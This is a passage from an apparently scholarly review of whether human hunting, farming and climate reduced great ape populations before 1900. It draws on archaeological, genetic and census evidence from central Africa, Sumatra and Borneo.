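Those villagers later left, and the trees provide some evidence of when. Morin-Rivat and colleagues used an inventory of 1.77 million trees and focused on four species whose seedlings need large sunlit clearings, such as abandoned fields. A healthy tree population has many young trees and few old ones. These four species had plenty of large trees and hardly any small ones, which suggests that clearings had stopped appearing. Dividing the most common trunk diameter by the average yearly growth gave an age of about 150 years, so the clearings became scarce around 1850.

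Morin-Rivat and colleagues' main explanation, European colonisation, fits the tree dates poorly. Under colonisation, officials forced villagers to settle along rivers and roads, companies took them for labour, and sleeping sickness spread. But Europeans explored the area only after 1875, about a generation after the tree ages suggest that farming declined. Young trees grow slowly in shade, so the trees may be older than estimated and the gap wider. Either the tree dates are too rough to separate 1850 from 1885, or raids and wars had begun to empty the forest before the colonists came.

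Radiocarbon dates from the Sangha region fall off after 1800, but they don't settle the matter because, as Oslisly and colleagues note, archaeologists rarely pay to date remains they can already recognise as recent. The general downward trend is still clear enough. Malhi and colleagues also conclude that the slave trade and forced resettlement reduced farming across broad areas of the forest.

This history affects the baseline for modern ape declines. By 1900, many people had recently left the forests of central Africa. If ape numbers had risen in the abandoned fields and valleys, the twentieth-century decline started from an unusually high point. No survey shows such a rise, but it is possible, so treating 1900 as the natural state of the forest is risky.

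### Sumatra and Borneo

The earliest evidence of modern humans alongside apes in Southeast Asia is two human teeth. The Dutch anatomist Eugène Dubois collected them in the nineteenth century from Lida Ajer, a cave in the highlands of western Sumatra, along with many teeth of orangutans and other rainforest animals. Kira Westaway and colleagues returned to the cave, dated its deposits, and concluded in *An early modern human presence in Sumatra 73,000–63,000 years ago* (2017) that people had reached the island by then. Critics doubt that Dubois's teeth came from the layers the team dated. Ben Arous and colleagues share this caution, calling rainforest living in Asia and Oceania firmly documented from 45,000 years ago and only "perhaps" as early as 73,000.

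Some of the firmer evidence comes from Niah Cave in Sarawak, in northern Borneo, where people left tools, hearths and food remains nearly 50,000 years ago. Low sea levels joined Borneo and Sumatra to the mainland at the time, so people could walk there. They shared the region with orangutans from the start and hunted some of them, but judging how much that hunting mattered requires evidence from across the orangutans' former range.

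Most early sites are in caves near what was then the coast or along rivers. In the Kelabit Highlands, a plateau in the interior of Borneo, the known traces of people go back only several thousand years, and much of the mountainous interior may have stayed almost empty until farming communities spread inland. A single cave in central Borneo could greatly lengthen that record, as the excavation at Bété I did when it made the record of people in African rainforest more than eight times longer. The conclusion that few people lived in the interior would be harder to overturn, because it was very thinly settled even in the early twentieth century.

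Dutch and British colonial officials together counted about 3 million people on Borneo in the 1930s, or four per square kilometre, most of them on the coasts and lower rivers. Censuses around 2020 counted about 23 million, or 31 per square kilometre.

Outside demand for Borneo's forest products grew independently of the island's population. Chinese merchants had bought camphor, rattan and edible birds' nests there for many centuries, but collectors could gather these without clearing the forest. According to Goossens and colleagues, commercial exploitation of the forests of Sabah, in the north-east, began in 1890 and accelerated in the 1950s and again in the 1970s. Loggers were cutting timber there long before Borneo became densely populated by world standards.

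### Population and income since 1900

Nobody counted most Africans in 1900. Colonial officials often estimated a district's population from the number of taxpayers or huts, and people had good reasons to avoid being listed. Historians therefore start from the better figures for about 1950 and project backwards using assumed growth rates. Frankema and Jerven, in *African Population Database 1850-1960*, describe the results as best guesses. Their paper *Writing History Backwards or Sideways* (2013) argues that even the usual total for 1950 is too low.

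If the assumed population growth rate is wrong by half a percentage point a year, the estimate for 1900 will be wrong by more than a fifth. Manning's *African Population Projections, 1850–1960* puts the continent's population at 175 million in 1930, where an older figure was 140 million, and at just over 220 million in 1950. That is growth of about 1.2% a year, compared with 2.3% starting from 140 million. Anyone comparing ape declines with human population growth would therefore see a surge with the older figure and a moderate rise with Manning's.

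The table combines these estimates with rounded United Nations figures, which come from *World Population Prospects* for the years since 1950. For 1900, the African total comes from the UN's *The World at Six Billion* (1999) and the Indonesian total from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The DRC contains more than half of Africa's lowland rainforest, and Indonesia has most of the world's orangutans.

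| Population | About 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 133 million, probably too low | Just over 220 million | Just over 800 million | 1.5 billion |
| DRC | No count; about 10 million in the 1920s | 12 million | 50 million | 109 million |
| Indonesia | 40–45 million | 70 million | 210 million | 283 million |

National population totals are a crude measure of pressure on apes. More than half of all Indonesians live on Java, which has no wild orangutans, and many Congolese live in cities or in savanna. Local density matters more. Malhi and colleagues report that deforestation in Africa tends to increase once an area has more than about ten rural people per square kilometre. The central and western Congo Basin is still mostly below that level.

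The income figures are even less reliable. Our World in Data reproduces a warning from the Maddison Project, the main source of long-run income estimates, that sub-Saharan Africa has no official statistics fully covering national output before 1950. Any figure for income per head in the Congo in 1900 would therefore be largely invented. Indonesia has better colonial records. Maddison estimated its income per head at roughly $740 in 1900, $840 in 1950 and $3,200 in 2000, all in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. For the DRC, his estimates fall from about $570 in 1950 to $220 in 2000. The World Bank puts 2024 income per head at about $650 in the DRC and $4,900 in Indonesia, but those figures are in current dollars and can't be compared with Maddison's.

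Some countries have official series that start a little later. The World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Congo* begin in 1960, when the Republic of the Congo, the DRC's smaller neighbour, had an income of about $125 a head. The figure rose to $195 by 1969, partly because of inflation.

Between 1950 and 2000, the population of Indonesia tripled and its people became much richer, while the population of the DRC, the other of the two largest ape countries, quadrupled and its people became much poorer. Anyone who claims that apes decline with "the economy" therefore has to specify whether they mean population or income.

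Malhi and colleagues report that African countries rich in oil and minerals tend to lose forest most slowly, so higher income doesn't always mean more clearing. Oil money raises wages and makes local farm exports uncompetitive, so the country imports food and people move to the towns. Across Africa's rainforests, net deforestation fell from 590,000 hectares a year in the 1990s to 290,000 in the 2000s, while the population kept growing. Clearing has since increased in the DRC.

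Demand can also come from far away and have little effect on local incomes. Logging companies hold concessions over about 44 million hectares of central African forest. They usually take one or two trees per hectare, compared with ten to twenty in Southeast Asia, so most of the forest remains standing. But the tracks they cut let hunters reach places that used to be several days' walk from a road.

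### What coexistence meant

A rough calculation suggests that people and apes had little contact during their long coexistence. Central Africa now has about 1.8 million square kilometres of rainforest. If one person lived on every ten square kilometres, a plausible density for hunter-gatherers, the forest would hold about 180,000 people. Over 40,000 years, a population of that size would live about 7 billion person-years. The DRC's present population would live that many in about 65 years.

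The comparison is unfair in some respects, since most Congolese never enter ape habitat and the forest was smaller during the ice age, but it shows why counting the years of coexistence exaggerates the evidence. People with modern minds did live in the same regions as apes for tens of thousands of years, and in at least some places they used the same forests, so the coexistence proposition is true. But for most of that time, most apes probably had very few human neighbours, so their survival is weak evidence that they can live beside many.

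Human pressure on apes did not increase steadily over time either. In 700 CE, about 1,500 years after people first smelted iron in southern Cameroon, a gorilla in the forests of northern Congo might have lived its whole life without meeting a human.

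## Did apes decline before people farmed?

Orangutans lost most of their range before anyone farmed in Southeast Asia, and people probably contributed to the loss. Gorillas also seem to have declined long before farming, but nobody has found evidence that people were responsible.

### The orangutan's lost range

Late in the Pleistocene, orangutans lived from southern China through mainland Southeast Asia to Java. Every known record from the Holocene comes from Borneo or Sumatra, according to *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies in the tropical Asia-Pacific*. Spehar, Sheil and colleagues (2018), in *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene*, estimate that orangutans had about 20% of their original range left by 12,000 years ago. Intensive farming began in different parts of the region between about 4,000 and 500 years ago, so orangutans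 had lost most of their range thousands of years before it. Several species of orangutan lived in the Pleistocene, and those on the mainland and Java died out there.

The lack of later fossils is stronger evidence here than it would be in Africa, because many of the Asian sites are limestone caves, which preserve bones and teeth far better than acidic forest soil does. A few orangutans may have survived on the mainland after 12,000 years ago without leaving fossils, but a large population probably would have left some.

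Spehar and colleagues argue that orangutans also became scarcer in the forests where they survived. They counted teeth and skull fragments from 14 fossil sites and compared the counts with surveys of living animals at 13 modern sites.

| Group | Average fossil specimens per site | Average living animals per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Orangutans | 182 | 1.81 |
| Monkeys | 218 | 47.94 |
| Gibbons | 6 | 8.75 |

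The fossil sites have about 84 orangutan specimens for every 100 monkey specimens. Modern forests have about four orangutans for every 100 monkeys. If the fossils reflected the numbers of living animals at the time, orangutans would have become roughly twenty times rarer relative to monkeys.

But fossil counts and the density of living animals are different measures. Orangutan teeth are large, so they may survive better and be easier to find. Porcupines also carry bones into caves to gnaw them, and they may prefer some kinds to others. Spehar and colleagues reply that such biases cannot explain why orangutans declined so much more than other primates. But a bias that affects only the fossil counts would produce that pattern even if the living populations had never changed.

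Spehar and colleagues added to the problem by using only fossil sites with more than 20 orangutan specimens. They did this to avoid very small samples, but it excluded places where orangutans were rare. The gibbon figures are also hard to believe. If they were right, orangutans would have become more than 140 times rarer relative to gibbons, and gibbons nearly seven times as common relative to monkeys. More likely, gibbon remains seldom ended up in the caves. The loss of range is therefore much better established than the fall in density.

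### Hunters at Niah Cave

The best evidence that early people hunted orangutans comes from Niah Cave in northern Borneo, which people used until about 4,000 years ago. They commonly hunted orangutans there by the end of the Pleistocene, and may have done so as early as 45,000 years ago. Sharma and colleagues report that orangutans make up more than 30% of the non-human primate remains from the cave.

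The hunters' weapons seem to have improved. Layers from the end of the Pleistocene contain bone points and stingray spines that once tipped light throwing spears or arrows. Tree-dwelling primates, including orangutans, rose from about 15% of the animal remains before 35,000 years ago to between 23% and 49% around 12,000 years ago. Spehar and colleagues conclude that the new weapons let people reach animals high in the trees and became widespread in Southeast Asia at about that time. The blowgun, which works well at distances over 20 metres, probably came to Borneo only after 4,000 years ago.

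Better weapons are a plausible reason for the change at Niah, but forest was also spreading again as the ice age ended. Hunters with the same weapons would have brought home more tree-dwelling animals if there were more trees near the cave. The percentages of these animals would also have risen if people had caught fewer pigs and deer.

Even light hunting or capture can be too much for such slow breeders. In simulations cited by Spehar and colleagues, removing only 2% to 3% of a population each year was unsustainable, however large the population was. If 100 hunter-gatherers shared 1,000 square kilometres of forest with 1,000 orangutans and killed 20 to 30 of them a year, or about one for every four people, the orangutans would eventually disappear. These densities are only illustrative, but a sparse human population could plausibly have hunted at that rate.

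Yet orangutans survived around Niah for more than 30,000 years after people may have started hunting them, and their remains disappear from the cave only in the Holocene. Either people killed too few to cause a steady decline, or orangutans kept arriving from forests where nobody hunted them. Niah therefore shows that Pleistocene people could kill orangutans, but it is poor evidence that they could quickly wipe them out.

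### The case for climate

The main alternative explanation is that the orangutans' forests shrank. During the coldest part of the last ice age, from about 24,000 to 18,000 years ago, Southeast Asia became cooler, drier and more seasonal, and savanna replaced much of the closed forest. Large areas of rainforest remained near what are now Borneo and Sumatra. On this account, orangutans elsewhere died out because the remaining forest was too small or scattered, or had too little fruit. By the time the forest spread again, rising seas had separated the two islands from the mainland, and the surviving orangutans could not return.

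Some fossil sites fit this account. At Batu Caves in Malaysia and Punung in Java, the vegetation became more open in the late Pleistocene, and orangutans then disappeared from the deposits. Genetic evidence also suggests that open country restricted their movement. Land connected Borneo and Sumatra as recently as about 10,000 years ago, but *Genomes reveal marked differences in the adaptive evolution between orangutan species* found no substantial gene exchange between the islands' orangutans in the last 500,000 years, apart from a small amount of mixing about 44,000 years ago. The researchers suspect savanna, large rivers or both kept the populations apart.

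Researchers still disagree about how much forest disappeared. *Mitochondrial Phylogeny Reveals Deep Intraspecific Divergence and Fine‐Scale Regional Structure in Orangutans* describes early studies that inferred a broad savanna barrier and later ones that found forested corridors may have persisted even in the coldest periods. Research on rainforest birds suggests that forests repeatedly separated and rejoined.

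Climate change can drive an ape lineage to extinction where no modern humans live. *Gigantopithecus blacki*, a relative of the orangutan, was the largest known primate, at about 3 metres tall and 200 to 300 kilograms. It lived in southern China from more than 2 million years ago, and scientists know it only from four jaws and almost 2,000 teeth. Using 157 dates from 22 caves, a team estimated that it died out between 295,000 and 215,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* is not known in the region until much later. Older kinds of human lived in Asia at the time, but there is no evidence that they contributed to the extinction.

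Pollen from the caves shows that the forest became more seasonal and more open before *Gigantopithecus* disappeared. Its earlier fossil teeth have clear bands of strontium and barium, which the team interprets as signs of a varied diet that changed with the seasons. In later teeth the bands are blurred, which suggests a narrower diet and long-term stress. *Gigantopithecus* lived on the ground and seems to have fallen back on poor, fibrous food when fruit became scarce.

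The orangutans in the same part of China survived this change. Their teeth show less stress, and they began to use more open habitats. The extinction of *Gigantopithecus* shows that a changing climate can end an ape lineage, but the orangutans' survival makes climate a less convincing explanation for what happened to them 200,000 years later.

### Testing climate against hunting

The strongest objection to a purely climatic explanation is that orangutans remained widespread in southern China and Southeast Asia through repeated earlier ice ages, some of which changed the environment about as much as the last one did. The main difference during the last one was the presence of modern humans. Orangutans may have retreated in each cold period and later recovered, but rising seas alone cannot explain why they failed to recover this time, because the seas also rose after earlier ice ages.

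Orangutans also tolerated a wider range of habitats than their present distribution suggests. Spehar and colleagues used the mix of animal species at fossil sites to estimate tree cover, and found that orangutans lived in both closed and partly open forest. At Niah they remained through many shifts between rainforest and more open vegetation. *Oxygen isotopes in orangutan teeth reveal recent and ancient climate variation* reports values for older Sumatran teeth within the upper part of the modern range. These may indicate a slightly drier climate, but they cannot show how orangutans would have coped with severe drying.

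Gibbons and macaques survived in many places where orangutans did not. Gibbons spend nearly all their time in the trees, so their survival on the mainland shows that some forest remained. Supporters of the climate explanation argue that orangutans suffered more when fruit was scarce because their larger bodies and brains needed more food. But living orangutans often eat a wider variety of foods, including bark and leaves, than gibbons in the same forest.

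Hunting could explain the difference at least as well. Orangutans are larger, slower and easier to spot than gibbons, and they reproduce more slowly. People can hunt smaller, faster-breeding animals for a very long time without wiping them out. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the archaeologist Noel Amano as saying that all the small mammal species found among the food remains of early rainforest hunters in Sri Lanka are still abundant there. The survival of gibbons and macaques rules out a complete loss of forest, but it doesn't show whether hunger or hunting killed the orangutans.

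The timing of the decline is harder to explain by human activity. If people caused the decline, it should have come after they arrived, adopted new weapons or cleared forest. The dates below come from Spehar and colleagues.

| Area | Earliest modern humans | Later change in hunting or land use | Orangutan decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Southeast Asia | At least 70,000 years ago | Projectile weapons widespread around 12,000 years ago | Gone by about 12,000 years ago |
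| Java | At least 40,000 years ago | Projectile weapons widespread around 12,000 years ago | Gone by about 12,000 years ago |
| Sumatra | 73,000–63,000 years ago | Substantial burning and clearing by 11,000, possibly 18,000, years ago | Genetic decline from about 24,000 years ago |
| Northern Borneo | About 50,000 years ago | Bone points at Niah around 12,000 years ago | Present at Niah until the Holocene |

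None of these rows shows a clear cause followed by an effect. On the mainland and Java, the orangutans had already gone by about the time the weapons became widespread. In Sumatra, the genetic decline began at least 6,000 years before the first substantial clearing. Spehar and colleagues say that decline had no detectable environmental trigger, although by their own dates it coincides with the start of the coldest period. Every date has a wide margin of error, and wooden or bamboo weapons older than the surviving bone points may have rotted away. The dates match well enough to make hunting a serious possibility, but not closely enough to confirm it.

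On the mainland, more than 50,000 years passed between the arrival of people and the end of the main loss. Slow, steady hunting cannot explain this delay. A population that shrank by 0.01% a year would lose more than 99% of its members in 50,000 years. For orangutans to have stayed widespread for most of that time, hunting across most of their range must have been light enough for births to replace the animals killed.

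People may have kept mostly to the coasts and rivers, as they seem to have done in Borneo, or preferred easier prey until their weapons improved. The way people changed the habitat does not explain the delay, because they may have begun changing it as soon as they arrived. The Max Planck Society's *Humans have been altering tropical forests for at least 45,000 years* reports that hunter-gatherers were burning parts of Southeast Asia's forest 45,000 years ago.

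Some evidence from more recent centuries suggests that a few hunters can eliminate apes from a forest without farming it. Orangutans are missing from seemingly suitable parts of Borneo where nomadic hunter-gatherers, such as the Punan, used to range. Spehar and colleagues think these nomads affected orangutans more than settled rice farmers did, because the farmers spent less time hunting and mostly hunted near their fields. They cite a release of captive orangutans at Bukit Batikap in central Borneo as a check on whether the forest itself was unsuitable. Estimates of the share that survived three years range from 27% to 90%, so the forest can probably feed orangutans. Three years is too short, however, to show that they can maintain a population there. Recent nomads also had blowguns, which Pleistocene hunters in Borneo probably lacked.

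Spehar and colleagues favor an explanation that combines climate and human activity. In earlier ice ages, orangutan populations shrank and broke up, then recovered when forest returned. In the last one, people also hunted them and cleared some forest, and in most places the populations did not recover. This explanation fits the fact that orangutans survived earlier cold periods and declined only long after people arrived. It is also difficult to disprove, because it is compatible with climate causing most of the decline in one place and hunting causing most of it in another.

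The same researchers made a stronger claim to general readers in the World Economic Forum's *Orangutans have learnt to coexist with humans for 70,000 years* (2018), which says that climate probably had some effect but that ancient humans nearly wiped out the orangutan. The archaeological evidence does not justify that much confidence. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Retracing 45,000 Years of 'Emptying Forests'* (2021) describes another team's review of 45,000 years of remains of hunted primates in South and Southeast Asia. That team concluded that the environment appears to have affected past primate numbers and ranges more than people did. But their conclusion covers many species and applies mainly to the Holocene, after orangutans had lost most of their range.

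The late-decline proposition is therefore false for Asia. Orangutans had lost about four-fifths of their range before farming, and long before the twentieth century. People probably contributed, because orangutans had survived similar climates when people were absent, but how much they contributed is unknown. If they did contribute, they did not need farms or a large population to do so. They may have needed better weapons, which count as part of the scale of expansion.

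### Gorillas in the Pleistocene

African apes have left too few fossils for a similar map. The known chimpanzee fossils are teeth about 500,000 years old from the Kapthurin Formation in Kenya (Mondanaro, Melchionna and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence for multiple past introgressions among chimpanzee subspecies during warming periods*). Wild chimpanzees no longer live in Kenya, so their range must have shrunk in at least one direction, but a single site cannot show when or why. Nearly all other evidence about African apes in the Pleistocene comes from their genes.

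Van der Valk and colleagues estimate that gorillas had an effective population size of around 40,000 a million years ago. It began to decline about 200,000 years ago, most steeply in eastern gorillas, which have had a low effective size ever since they began to diverge from western gorillas. About 80,000 years ago, Cross River gorillas started to decline faster than western lowland gorillas.

Living eastern gorillas are less genetically diverse than western lowland gorillas. The two copies of an eastern gorilla's genome differ at 0.55 to 0.80 places in every thousand, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 in a western lowland gorilla. Recent inbreeding explains some of the gap, but *Ghost admixture in eastern gorillas* also interprets the greater diversity of western lowland gorillas as a sign that their effective population was large for a long time.

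Other studies point to a sharper fall in the west. *Discovery of gorilla MHC-C expressing C1 ligand for KIR* (Hans and Vigilant, 2017) cites three genome studies for a fourfold drop in the effective population size of western lowland gorillas about 30,000 to 50,000 years ago. Hans and Vigilant themselves examined genes that help the immune system recognise infected cells. Such genes usually vary a great deal within a species, but the gorillas had relatively few variants. For one of these genes, the two most common variants made up more than 60% of the copies in 33 unrelated gorillas.

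Hans and Vigilant considered whether a disease had caused this loss by favouring a few variants. That would normally leave one successful variant and many rare recent offshoots. They found several old variants and few rare ones, so they concluded that a series of bottlenecks was more likely. Dividing a population into separate groups can also produce a shortage of rare variants. They think this is unlikely to explain the uniformity they found, though they could not completely rule out that their gorillas came from a few similar populations.

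The reported fourfold drop overlaps with the earliest known presence of modern humans in the Congo Basin, at least 40,000 years ago. This is the most suggestive match between human presence and an ape decline in Pleistocene Africa, but it is weak evidence. The drop could have happened at any time within a 20,000-year period, and people may have arrived before the date of the earliest known site. Archaeologists know of no collection of butchered gorilla bones from that time comparable to the remains at Niah.

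Genetic studies give conflicting results on whether western gorillas were declining then. Older PSMC curves show an increase at about that time, but van der Valk and colleagues doubt it. Dates for other events vary even more. Published estimates of when western lowland and Cross River gorillas separated range from 17,800 to 454,000 years ago, depending on the researchers' assumptions.

Climate is a plausible cause of the gorilla decline, since much of the present forest belt was savanna during the last ice age. Hans and Vigilant note that forests later recovered, which allowed separated gorilla populations to expand and mix. But the timing is a problem for this explanation too, because the reported drop came several thousand years before the coldest part of the ice age, and the longer decline began before the ice age started.

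Human pressure could explain the long decline in the east, because people have lived in eastern Africa for as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. So could the smaller, more fragmented forests there. Without sites that have evidence of both people and gorillas, we cannot tell from the genetic data which explanation is right.

### Chimpanzees and their forest refuges

It is uncertain whether the curves for chimpanzees show changes in their numbers. In *On the Demographic History of Chimpanzees and Some Consequences of Integrating Population*, Steux, Couloigner and colleagues (2025) treated each subspecies as a set of smaller populations that sometimes exchanged migrants, and looked for changes in migration that would reproduce its PSMC curve. Their model correctly predicted how much genetic variation each subspecies has today and how much its local populations differ. It overestimated the differences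 between subspecies, probably because it left out later interbreeding between them.

That model works within each subspecies, so chimpanzees may have become more or less isolated without their numbers changing much. This is the most important recent revision of the African evidence, because deaths no longer have to explain every fall in a curve.

Climate could have changed the amount of contact between chimpanzee subspecies. Mondanaro and colleagues studied the Dahomey Gap, a strip of dry country in Ghana, Togo and Benin that separates western chimpanzees from the other subspecies. In their simulations, tropical forest covered about 22% of the area 163,000 years ago, 6% at the height of the last ice age and 17% in preindustrial times. They used the simulated climate and vegetation to find the easiest routes between the subspecies over 250,000 years. The best times for western chimpanzees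 to meet the others were 163,000, 99,000 and 7,000 years ago, depending on the subspecies.

Those dates mark when contact was possible, which may not be when it happened. Earlier genetic work dated one episode of mixing between western and eastern chimpanzees to about 16,700 years ago, whereas the simulation favours 99,000 years ago for that pair. The genetic date is itself very uncertain. Still, the simulations support the idea that connections between chimpanzee populations changed with the forest, regardless of what people were doing.

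Chimpanzees may also have kept more forest during the ice age than researchers used to think. *Quantitative estimates of glacial refugia for chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) since the Last* modelled suitable habitat over the past 120,000 years and found up to about 60,000 square kilometres of possible refuges that earlier work had missed. These areas now have many species of figs and palms, both important foods for chimpanzees.

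The refuge maps cannot show whether people reduced chimpanzee numbers. The model's inputs included estimated human population density, along with temperature, rainfall and places where chimpanzees live now. The model therefore includes a relationship between human density and where chimpanzees live, based mostly on data from a period when hunting and land clearing had already changed where chimpanzees could live. If chimpanzees once thrived in places where people have since killed them all, the model could wrongly classify those places as poor habitat.

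Newer genomic resources should improve these reconstructions, but they have not yet settled the history of African apes. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* fills in repetitive regions that earlier comparisons left out. *A curated dataset of great ape genome diversity* (2025) contains 332 genomes, from 198 chimpanzees, 77 gorillas, 41 orangutans and only 16 bonobos. More genomes will help researchers distinguish a smaller population from a more divided one, but identifying the cause of a decline will also require dates precise enough to compare with archaeological sites.

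The answer is less certain for Africa than for Asia. Gorillas probably did decline before farming, although some of the apparent fall may come from populations separating. It is doubtful that chimpanzees as a whole declined at all. There is no direct evidence that people caused a decline in either, but there are so few ape fossils and early human sites in the rainforest that such evidence would be easy to miss.

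## Did farming, iron and guns reduce apes before 1900?

Orangutans on Borneo were probably declining before commercial logging began there, and hunting is the most likely reason. The evidence for African apes is weaker and comes mostly from one small population, the Cross River gorillas. Researchers cannot say with any confidence how large the early decline was in either case.

### Farming and weapons in Borneo

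Several changes could have harmed orangutans between the arrival of farmers and the start of commercial logging. The dates in the table come from Spehar and colleagues, except those in the first row, which come from Sharma and colleagues, and the last, which come from Goossens and colleagues.

| Change in Borneo | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| First farmers arrive | 5,000–4,000 years ago |
| Hunters begin to use blowguns | Some time after 4,000 years ago |
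| People burn and clear forest in many places | From 3,000 years ago |
| Iron tools spread slowly inland | 1,000–500 years ago |
| Guns become easier to get, and colonial rulers suppress headhunting | From the 18th century |
| Commercial logging begins in Sabah | 1890 |

The first farmers probably did little damage to the forest. In the Kelabit Highlands, people were growing sago 3,000 years ago but did not clear large areas for rice until about 450 years ago, when long-distance trade brought metal tools. Sharma and colleagues, who think the arrival of farmers may explain the orangutan decline, acknowledge that there is no direct evidence that farmers seriously harmed orangutan habitat.

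Hunting may also have increased because colonial rulers banned headhunting. Headhunting had made it dangerous to travel far from one's village, so large areas of forest had few hunters. Meijaard and colleagues cite a 1931 account by E. Banks, who thought these areas had sheltered wildlife and blamed the ban for the rapid loss of the Sumatran rhinoceros. In some places people also wanted orangutan skulls for rituals that had once used human ones. If Banks was right, the end of headhunting put orangutans in more danger even where the human population and its weapons stayed the same.

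### Two dates for the Bornean collapse

Goossens and colleagues studied the Lower Kinabatangan floodplain in Sabah, where large-scale logging and agriculture began in the mid-1950s. They collected hair and dung in 2001 and identified 200 orangutans from the DNA. All nine groups they sampled had fewer rare genetic variants than a stable population should have, which is a sign of a bottleneck.

The dating program was too slow to run on every animal, so the team used 27 from one side of the 200-metre-wide Kinabatangan River and 26 from the other, and treated the two groups as independent tests. Both gave nearly the same result. Effective population size had fallen from about 5,000 to about 30, and the median date for the start of the fall was 210 years ago. The probability that it started more than 10,000 years ago dropped from 62% in the prior to 1.4% after the analysis. The team concluded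 that recent human changes to the forest were the main cause.

Their figures support a decline within the last few thousand years, but they don't show that it began with logging. Commercial logging in Sabah began only 111 years before the team collected its samples. The probability that the decline began in the last century is slightly more than a third, so it more likely began earlier.

The team also assumed a generation of 8 years. Using the more realistic 25 years makes every date about three times older and moves the median to roughly 650 years ago. The one-in-five chance that the decline began in the last 35 years becomes a one-in-five chance that it began in the last 109 years, which is almost exactly when commercial logging started. With 25-year generations, the study therefore implies about a four-in-five chance that the decline began before commercial logging.

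Goossens and colleagues tested longer generations, but mainly to see whether ice-age climate, early hunters or the first farmers could have caused the decline. Doubling the generation length raised the probability that the decline dated from before 5,000 years ago to only 7%. This is good evidence against those explanations for the Kinabatangan, but it doesn't rule out blowguns, iron tools or firearms.

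They also point out that the most probable date lies in the last few decades. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the distribution is wide. The last 10 years hold 10% of the probability, or 1% per year. The period from 35 to 210 years ago holds 30%, but over 175 years, or less than 0.2% per year. The most likely year is therefore recent, even though the decline probably began much earlier.

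Sharma and colleagues sampled more of the island. Their six sites included the Lower Kinabatangan, Danum Valley (also in Sabah) and several places in the west and south, with between 6 and 29 animals from each. They compared four periods in which the decline could have begun:

- the last 200 years, the period of commercial forest exploitation
- 200 to 5,000 years ago, after farmers arrived
- 5,000 to 40,000 years ago, when hunter-gatherers were present
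- 40,000 to 100,000 years ago, when climate would have been the likely cause

The researchers scored each period with a Bayes factor, which measures how much the data raise the odds of one hypothesis over the others. By convention, a value from 3 to 10 is substantial support and anything higher is strong. The farming period scored between 5.1 and 6.3, and no other period scored above 2.3.

That result is weaker evidence that farmers reduced orangutan numbers than it sounds. The period lasts until about 1800, so it also includes blowguns, iron tools and the first guns. The best-supported part was 200 to 2,000 years ago, long after farmers reached Borneo. Those dates seem to assume 8-year generations, because they match the medians calculated that way. With 25-year generations, the same part would run from about 600 to 6,000 years ago and include the arrival of farmers. Whether the first farmers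 could plausibly have caused the decline therefore depends largely on how long an orangutan generation is.

| | Goossens and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Animals used for dating | 53, from two groups on one floodplain | 126, from six sites |
| Microsatellites | 14 | 12 |
| Median start, 8-year generations | About 210 years ago | 358–1,499 years ago |
| Median start, 25-year generations | About 650 years ago (converted from the 8-year figure) | 1,188–4,685 years ago |
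| Population structure | Judged too weak to matter | Contributes to the signal but does not explain all of it |
| Preferred explanation | Recent forest loss | Arrival of farmers, possibly with other causes |

### What would reconcile the two dates?

The two studies' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. Benoît Goossens, Lounès Chikhi and Michael Bruford worked on both studies, which used the same dating method. With 8-year generations, the lowest median in the later study is about 150 years older than the median in the earlier study. That difference is small, given that the middle half of the later study's probability runs from 144 to 9,175 years ago.

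Part of the remaining difference may be real. Sharma and colleagues found that the decline probably began within the last 500 years in the Lower Kinabatangan and at Tuanan, in the south, but earlier at Danum Valley, Sungai Lading and Sabangau. Hunters, iron and loggers reached different forests at different times, so there is no reason to expect the decline to have begun at the same time across the whole island.

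An early decline followed by a modern crash could also explain both results, because a model with only one decline would tend to put the date between the two. The model may also date recent crashes too early. Goossens and colleagues mention Australia's northern hairy-nosed wombat, which fell from thousands to fewer than 30 in about 120 years. A related method indicated that the wombats had been declining for much longer. Either they really had been, or the method dated a recent crash too early, in which case some of the older orangutan dates could also be too early.

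The size of the collapse is even less certain than its date. Goossens and colleagues argued that groups on the same side of the river were too similar for population structure to create a false signal of a bottleneck, since only about 2.5% of the genetic variation lay between groups. But Sharma and colleagues found that 5% to 20% lay between sites elsewhere on Borneo. The estimate also depends on the program used. The same pooled samples gave a roughly 3- to 20-fold decline in one program and a 340- to 540-fold decline in an older version of it.

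A rough calculation shows that the largest of these figures can't apply to the whole island. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015 and still had tens of thousands left, so it must have had at least 150,000 in 1999. If the population had already fallen a hundredfold by then, it would once have been 15 million, or about 20 per square kilometre across the entire island. Meijaard and colleagues report that modern densities rarely exceed 5 per square kilometre. Orangutans may have been more common in the past, but they probably didn't live across the whole island, mountains included, at four times the density of today's best forests. The genetic estimates may be correct measures of effective population size, but they can't be used as head counts.

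To model orangutan history more realistically, Nater, Greminger and colleagues (2015) simulated many possible histories and kept those whose genetic results resembled the real data (*Reconstructing the demographic history of orang-utans using Approximate Bayesian Computation*). They concluded that orangutan populations changed drastically in size and connectedness as the rainforest shrank and spread during the ice ages, and probably also because early people hunted them. They warn that overly simple models can hide a complicated history, a fair criticism of any model with only one decline.

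Old specimens could provide a more direct test. The German zoologist Emil Selenka collected about 400 orangutans between 1892 and 1895, just as commercial logging was beginning in Sabah. If whole genomes from animals like these already showed signs of a severe bottleneck, logging could not have caused it, and if they didn't, most of the collapse must have come later. The specimens would ideally come from the same forests as the modern samples, because otherwise differences between places could look like changes over time.

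### Orangutan encounters since Wallace

Nineteenth-century naturalists found orangutans easily. Alfred Russel Wallace collected 29 in Sarawak in 1855, and the Italian botanist Odoardo Beccari shot or saw 26 in 37 days. Fieldworkers today may search for a week or two without seeing one. Meijaard and colleagues tested whether this contrast reflects a real decline.

They first had to make hunting trips comparable with modern surveys. Where a collector had left a diary or book, they counted the animals he described. Otherwise they counted his museum specimens and divided by the number of days between the first specimen and the last. They counted a young orangutan as two animals if no female was collected the same day, because young ones are always with a female. Counting specimens leaves out animals the collector saw but did not shoot, so it probably makes the historical rate too low. For recent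 decades, they asked 30 researchers how many wild orangutans they had seen and over how many days.

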